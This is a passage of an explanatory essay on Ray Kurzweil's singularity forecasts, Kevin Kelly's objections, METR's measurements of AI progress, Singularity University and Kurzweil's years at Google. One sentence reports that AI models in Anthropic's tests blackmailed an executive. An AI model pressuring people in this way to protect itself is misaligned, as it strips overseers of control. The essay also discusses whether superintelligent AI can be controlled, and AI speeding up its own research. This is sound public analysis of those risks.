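Small changes in the doubling time add up quickly. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent longer than the one before, twenty doublings take 57 years instead of 20. If each takes 10 percent less time, twenty doublings take under nine years, and even infinitely many fit into ten. The curve then reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Steady doubling never produces a singularity of this kind, so anyone who uses it to date the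 singularity must decide how much change counts as one.

Kurzweil's own figures imply that the growth of computing power has sped up greatly. According to a Popular Science report collected in *Singularity Summit 2009*, he told the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 that computing power had grown a trillionfold since 1890 and a billionfold in the previous 25 years. If the reporter noted this correctly, computing power doubled about every nine years until the mid-1980s and every ten months after that. Wolf spoke at the same event, on "The 'petaflop macroscope'", but this didn't amount to endorsing Kurzweil, because the speakers disagreed widely. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, rejected copying the brain as the route to superintelligence.

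Reporters also confused what was supposed to be doubling. A month before the profile, *Get ready for a scary new world of life-enriching robot implants* quoted Kurzweil as saying that the rate of scientific and technical progress doubles every two decades, and concluded that the next half-century would bring 32 times as much progress as the last. Doubling every two decades gives less than six times as much, while 32 times requires doubling every decade, which is the figure Kurzweil usually gives. Both claims differ from the claim that knowledge doubles every year.

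AI progress has also sped up by the best current measure. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Length means how long skilled people need for the task, and most of the tasks involve software. METR estimated early on that time horizons doubled every seven months, a little over threefold growth per year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year. An earlier commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures don't show it yet.

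The evidence favours Kurzweil, with some reservations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures from 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. But it warned that the speed-up might not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. Many people who share METR's graph ignore this caveat. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes them for using the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

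### Kelly's change of mind

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, had joined Wolf in 2007 to start Quantified Self, a group for people who measure their own bodies and habits. He had also praised *The Singularity Is Near* in a blurb on the publisher's website, calling its claims well documented but so outrageous that, if true, they would mean "the beginning of utopia." He said the claims demanded an equally thorough response, and compared the book to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. The comparison was only partly a compliment, because the mass famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s never came.

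Kelly gave his own response in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He agreed that a machine smarter than people could very possibly emerge by 2045, and he imagined one appearing on 12 February of that year, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He wrote that "not much" would happen the next day, because intelligence alone doesn't solve problems. Kelly (2010) still expected AI to have enormous effects, writing in *A New Kind of Mind* that cheap AI able to learn and improve itself would disrupt our lives hundreds of times more than electricity had.

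By April 2017 he had become more sceptical. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, though he had used the phrase freely nine years earlier. The essay circulates as a Wired article, but Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* notes that it first appeared in Backchannel, an online magazine that Condé Nast owned and moved to Wired's website later that year. Kelly also put it on his blog, as The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He wrote that people who fear a takeover by superhuman AI make five assumptions without evidence:

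1. AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate.
2. The AIs we build will be general-purpose thinkers, as people are.
3. Silicon chips can reproduce human intelligence.
4. Intelligence has no upper limit.
5. Exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems.

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could still arrive even if all five assumptions Kelly disputed were false. He pointed out that it only needs to outperform us and doesn't need to be human or unlimited.

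### Squirrels, chimpanzees and center fielders

Kelly mainly argues that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on a single scale. Kelly thinks machines will outperform people at many things, but that no single machine will do so at everything.

Felten answered that playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting, yet all major league center fielders are far better at it than he is, because they beat him at each skill. A reader commented that we know which skills a center fielder needs, but don't have nearly as good a list for intelligence.

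The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning we aren't smarter than they are. Chimpanzees still survive only as long as we let them, and a machine could be as dangerous to us as we are to them even if it remained worse than us at several things.

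Today's models are as uneven as Kelly expected. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kelly's second point has held up less well. He argued that an engineer can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does a bit of everything will lose to specialised ones. Chess programs still beat chatbots at chess. But on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, which people also use to write software and answer email. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer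 can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four further checks, which found no errors.

The way the proof was produced fits Kelly's view better. He had predicted that people would solve the hardest problems by combining their own thinking with an alien kind. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude for months, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps unproved. But Torres notes that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, which leaves much less for the human partner to do.

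### Silicon, limits and levels

The third assumption rests on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that any general-purpose computer can in principle compute anything that is computable, including whatever a brain computes. Kelly objects that this holds only with unlimited time and memory. A mind on very different hardware wouldn't run at the same speed, so he concludes that only something like living tissue will think in a very human way.

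Kelly reaches this conclusion too quickly. Different hardware can be faster as well as slower, and if a copy of a brain runs a thousand times too slowly, ten more doublings in speed will fix it. If he is right anyway, his objection counts against uploading, and so against the last of Kurzweil's bridges. It doesn't rule out superintelligence, since Kelly himself thinks AI's chief asset will be its difference from us.

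Kelly argues that intelligence can't be limitless because nothing else physical is infinite. Russell lists this among the arguments that hardly merit refutation, and a limit far above human intelligence would indeed be no comfort. Kelly also asks why we couldn't already be at the maximum, but we aren't, at least in mathematics, where people had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

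Kelly's objection to the claim that AI is improving exponentially is stronger. The experts he asked had no measure that showed it, so he wrote to Kurzweil, who replied that AI improves by levels. Each new level takes exponentially more computing power and more complex algorithms, so exponential growth in these adds levels at a steady pace. For example, if each level takes ten times the computing power of the last and computing power doubles every year, a new level arrives every 3.3 years. Kelly pointed out that this is almost the opposite of an explosion. It is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim in the Turing test bet that a machine which reaches human intelligence will soar past it, unless one more level makes an enormous difference.

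METR has since produced the kind of measure Kelly couldn't find. Its latest report puts the best public models at task lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kelly could fairly reply that task length is only one dimension of intelligence, and that a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't twice as smart. But he also wrote that AIs were not getting twice as smart even every ten years, and it would be hard to find a measure of today's models that supports that claim.

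### Thinking is not enough

Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking hard. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real processes only because they leave something out, and scientists then have to test them against those processes at their natural speed.

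In *Thinkism*, Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and has a molecular machine two days later. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins in 2020, but it learned from structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring, and six years later there is still no molecular machine. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against Kelly either, because mathematics is the one science in which thinking alone can be enough.

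This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's health plan, which needs medicine to speed up within his lifetime, but less of one for the forecast about machines. Kelly is right that inventing better minds also takes experiments and trial and error, but AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to divide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is already speeding up this work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution accounts for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders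 can't properly check these findings.

A doubled pace is the beginning of the feedback loop for which Kelly saw no evidence in 2017, though it falls short of the overnight explosion he made fun of, and he always granted that AI would speed up science. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, two years before Kurzweil's date for human-level machines. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that Kurzweil, in his latest book, still expects people to extend their own minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

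Kelly ended his essay by admitting that he could be wrong and that people should work on making AI friendly. He compared superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern city planning. Russell also uses an asteroid, but his is on course to hit the Earth in 2069, and he asks whether we would wait until 2068 to act. Kelly's comparison only works if superhuman AI is very unlikely, and the pace of AI research in 2026 makes that hard to believe.

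## Singularity University and Kurzweil's move to Google

By the time Kelly published his doubts about superhuman AI in 2017, Kurzweil had been promoting the singularity through Singularity University for eight years and had worked at Google for more than four. Wired covered both.

### A school with an awkward name

Singularity University is a teaching company, not an accredited university. Wolf's 2008 profile describes a planning meeting at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, where participants debated dropping the word "singularity" and Kurzweil objected. The school's FAQ, quoted in Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, mentions an exploratory meeting in November 2007.

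The school kept "Singularity" in its name, and the people who had worried about the word had a point. Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference on 3 February 2009. The same day, a reader commenting on Slashdot's *NASA and Google To Back New "Singularity University"* (2009) asked whether Kurzweil was turning his cult into a religion. Another said the name fitted because the school was a black hole for money. One defender thought "religion" was the wrong label for something that relied so heavily on log-log plots.

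Kurzweil, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and several others founded Singularity University on 20 September 2008, according to NASA (2009). Diamandis got the idea while reading *The Singularity Is Near*. The school's main offering was a nine-week, $25,000 summer course covering ten fields, from AI and nanotechnology to law and finance. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the first class had about 40 students and that the school hoped for 120 the following summer.

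NASA contributed less than the headlines suggested. It leased the school space at Ames, and its press release named the centre's director, Pete Worden, as one of the founders. NASA then clarified that Worden had hosted the founding conference and offered advice, but that neither he nor any other NASA employee helped run the school. Google, the first "corporate founder", had given more than $250,000 by 2010, according to *Merely Human?*, Vance's report in the New York Times.

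In the launch announcement, SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), Kurzweil said that only accelerating technologies had the scale to deal with problems like disease, poverty and energy. Nobody quoted there mentioned a danger from AI, although Kurzweil had devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the dangers of these technologies. The course may have covered them under "policy, law and ethics", one of its ten fields.

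### From charity to company

*On the exponential curve*, in Wired's UK edition, describes a course from the inside, as does Vance's article in the New York Times. Vance describes Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, attending an evening session through a wheeled robot that showed his face on a screen and that he steered from a computer miles away. The audience of about 40 had each paid $15,000 for nine days, or nearly $1,700 a day. The summer students paid about $400 a day, so courses like this one were an obvious way for a school short of money to raise more.

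In July 2012 Wired's website published *Singularity University Converging Into Capitalist Machine*, Ryan Tate's report on the school's finances (summarised in Higher Ed Dive, 2012). The school had started as a non-profit, and its leaders were planning to turn it into a benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a social purpose as well as profit. A spokesman told Wired that they hadn't made a final decision. Tate found that state records already listed a new corporation, Singularity Education Group.

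The change went through in 2013. The school also opened a startup incubator, SU Labs, whose director told Fortune (*A different kind of incubator*, 2013) that it would turn away a company that might make a good return but did nothing for "humanity's grand challenges". This was a real restriction, since most incubators will take any company that looks profitable.

In December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced another purchase, which mattered more for how the public heard about superintelligence. It had acquired the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference, from the Singularity Institute. People often confused the two organisations, but the institute was Yudkowsky's, and it wanted to concentrate on research. The purchase transferred the best-known public event run by the people most worried about superintelligence to a school that taught executives how to profit from accelerating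 technology.

Google later raised its support to $1.5 million a year and then ended it, according to Wikipedia's article on Singularity University, which was titled *Singularity Group* in March 2026. The organisation says its income comes from memberships, programmes, events and partner contributions. It calls itself a for-profit company, so Tate had read the records correctly.

### Reading for meaning

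Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering. He had just started a company when Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, took an interest in it, and Google bought it.

Steven Levy interviewed Kurzweil for Wired in April 2013, in *How Ray Kurzweil Will Help Google Make the Ultimate AI Brain*. Kurzweil wanted to teach computers to understand language. Search engines at the time could match words and synonyms, but they didn't understand what the writer of a page meant. If they did, people could ask them much more complicated questions. Kurzweil planned to use the deep learning systems that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, was building.

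Kurzweil also repeated his date of 2029 for human-level AI and said that such a system would be conscious. He thought medicine was about 15 years from a "tipping point" in longevity.

Levy wrote in his introduction that people might find Google's work on AI thrilling, unsettling or both, but his questions deal with the thrilling part. He never asks whether people could keep control of a machine as intelligent as themselves, or what Google would do if they couldn't. The omission is understandable, since Google's most famous neural network in 2013 was one that had learned to recognise cats. Levy still had reason to ask, because Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 16 years, had just joined one of the richest companies in the world to help build them, and had been debating their dangers since Joy's essay.

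By 2017 Kurzweil's team was writing the short replies that Gmail suggests, which was useful but well short of an ultimate AI brain. The team also trained a model to read 200,000 books and answer questions about them. Kurzweil eventually managed about 40 people and faced a good deal of bureaucracy, and his boss suggested he might prefer to come up with ideas. He now advises Google's leaders. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* gives his title as "AI Visionary".

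Kurzweil says the group's work became part of large language models. Some of it may have, but eight other researchers, most of them at Google, designed the transformer, the architecture behind those models, and published it in 2017. Computers can now do what Kurzweil told Levy he wanted them to do, and deep learning was the right tool. As with brain scanning, he was better at predicting the result than at picking the people or the method that would produce it.

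### What Wired cut

Kurzweil made his most revealing remarks about losing control of AI in November 2017, and Wired left out part of them. He was speaking on stage with Nicholas Thompson, then Wired's editor in chief. Wired published an edited version of the conversation as *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics* (Thompson, 2017). The full transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*.

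Kurzweil began with the Human Genome Project. After seven years scientists had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics said the rest would take centuries. Kurzweil thought they were almost done, because seven doublings turn 1 percent into 128 percent, and he says they finished seven years later. The example illustrates how badly people judge exponential growth, but Kurzweil leaves out why the pace picked up. A private company, Celera, entered the race in 1998, and the public project sped up to avoid losing.

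Thompson asked Kurzweil what worried him. Kurzweil said the risks were existential, meaning they threaten the survival of civilisation, but within a few sentences he was talking about a poll on world poverty. His model for handling the risks was the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for DNA research. He claimed that accidents and abuses in biotechnology had so far harmed nobody. This overlooks the death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger in a gene-therapy trial in 1999. Regulators found that the researchers had broken the trial's own safety rules.

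Jaime Yassif of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, asked from the audience what technologists should do about existential risk. Kurzweil talked about engineered viruses and autonomous weapons, then said that no subroutine would keep an AI benign. There were technical strategies for biotechnology and nanotechnology, he explained, but "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable." If something more powerful than us were out to destroy us, he said, the best plan would be to avoid getting into that situation, and the next best would be to find an even more intelligent AI to take our side.

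The audience laughed, and Wired cut the passage. Its version keeps the line about uncontrollable intelligence but drops the contrast with biotechnology and both plans. It goes straight to his long-term strategy of practising good values now, because future machines will emerge from our society and reflect it.

The cut line was Kurzweil's only direct answer to the problem that had occupied Yudkowsky since 2001, though it could look expendable to an editor because it got a laugh. The answer contradicts itself, because if intelligence can't be controlled, nobody can control the more intelligent ally either. The cut also removed a contrast that undermines Kurzweil's own use of Asilomar as a model. Biologists can lock up a germ or destroy it, and Kurzweil was saying that AI researchers have nothing comparable.

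His long-term strategy has held up a little better than it should have. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually pick up human manners. But the models that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's tests had learned from the same kind of writing.

Wired also cut an exchange in which Kurzweil brought up Joy's essay and Thompson replied that he hadn't been at the magazine then. As a result, readers of the edited version weren't told that Wired had published the most famous objection to Kurzweil's views.

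### Levy goes back

Levy is more sceptical in *At 76, Ray Kurzweil, the man who wants to live forever* (2024) than in his 2013 interview. They met at a public library near Kurzweil's home, minutes after learning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had died. Kurzweil was taking about 80 pills a day. He told Levy that he had explained "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine outpaces ageing, to his 98-year-old aunt. She asked if he could hurry up, but died two weeks later.

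Levy pressed Kurzweil on what would happen if several copies of the same person went home to the same spouse. Kurzweil saw nothing wrong with having a copy but admitted he didn't have all the answers. Levy also called his views Panglossian, pointing out that Kurzweil concedes in his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, that AI might do more damage than the Second World War. Levy said he was worried about bad actors using AI.

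Kurzweil replied that the perils were unlikely and that people would have added intelligence to help avoid them. Kahneman had expected the transition to bring conflict, even violence. Added intelligence might help against a terrorist with an AI, if everyone else has better AIs, but it doesn't help if that intelligence is itself the danger. Levy didn't ask about that possibility, just as he hadn't in 2013.

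Asked elsewhere about "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, Kurzweil talked about jobs. According to Society for Science's *Society alum, Ray Kurzweil discusses the future of AI*, he pointed out that employment had risen despite 200 years of similar fears. This is true, but it doesn't address the probability of catastrophe.

### The forecasts so far

Thompson introduced Kurzweil in 2017 by saying that his early books were 96 or 98 percent accurate. Kurzweil had claimed 86 percent in 2010, and some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). A single percentage isn't very informative, because it counts easy and hard forecasts equally.

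| Forecast | Due | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human chess player | Before 2000 | TIME | Came true in 1997 |
| Mobile devices connect to a worldwide information network | 2000s | TIME | Came true |
| People print clothes from free designs | Early 2020s | Thompson | Failed |
| Builders routinely snap together 3-D printed modules | 2020s | Thompson | Far off, with three years left |
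| Longevity reaches a tipping point | About 2028 | Levy's 2013 interview | Not yet due |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2029 | Levy's 2013 interview | Not yet due |
| Brains connect directly to the cloud | 2030s | Council on Foreign Relations | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's predictions have been much more accurate for computing than for physical things. Since 1999 he has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI. At that time, leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio expected it to take far longer, but their estimates have since moved closer to his. His account of what experts used to expect has been somewhat inconsistent. In 2017 he said that experts at a Stanford conference had predicted a wait of hundreds of years, and in 2024 he said a hundred. He also qualified his own prediction in 2024, telling Levy that AI might not equal the best human poets by 2029 but would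 do so by 2032.

Kurzweil's longevity forecast has been less steady. In 2013 he expected the tipping point in about 2028. In his 2024 book, as reported in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he predicted that people would reach escape velocity by 2030. In June 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reported that he thought ageing could stop being a one-way street "within about a decade", which includes 2030 but allows a delay until 2036.

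Kurzweil is optimistic because he believes AI can simulate billions of possible cures in a few days, so researchers won't have to choose which ones to try. Kelly attacked this kind of reasoning as "thinkism", and his objection is especially strong here because a treatment meant to add decades to people's lives takes a long time to test.

The table omits the claim that a human-level machine will be conscious, because nobody knows how to test it. Kurzweil told Levy in 2024 that there is no scientific definition of consciousness. He thought language models were "not quite there yet" but would respond just as people do within a few years. He thought anyone who then denied that the models were conscious would have to deny that humans were too. That doesn't follow, because the models that passed for people in the San Diego Turing tests had learned from what people write, and their conversation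 alone can't show whether they feel anything.

### Kurzweil in 2026

In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil is keeping to his dates of 2029 and 2045. By contrast, Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders think the turning point has already come, with AI driving change faster than humans can keep up.

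The disagreement is partly about what "singularity" means. Kurzweil told Levy that the singularity comes when people combine their own thinking with the machine's and become superhuman. By that definition, AI could prove theorems and write most of the world's software without bringing about the singularity, as long as people had not combined their thinking with it.

Kurzweil's stake in connecting brains to computers goes beyond forecasting. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) identifies him as an adviser to Subsense, which develops brain–computer interfaces. In the article, he argues that machines that use language "did not come from Mars" and that expanding how we think is the definition of being human. He had used the Mars line with Thompson nine years earlier.

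The philosopher Susan Schneider in effect replies on the same page. She warns that after too many enhancements the person who remains may not be you, so people who enhance themselves could end their own lives without knowing it. Joy had a similar worry about uploading in 2000. Kurzweil's assurance that the machines are ours doesn't address this worry or establish what goals they will have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in the same collection that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment well enough to carry on because their model is "a nice guy".
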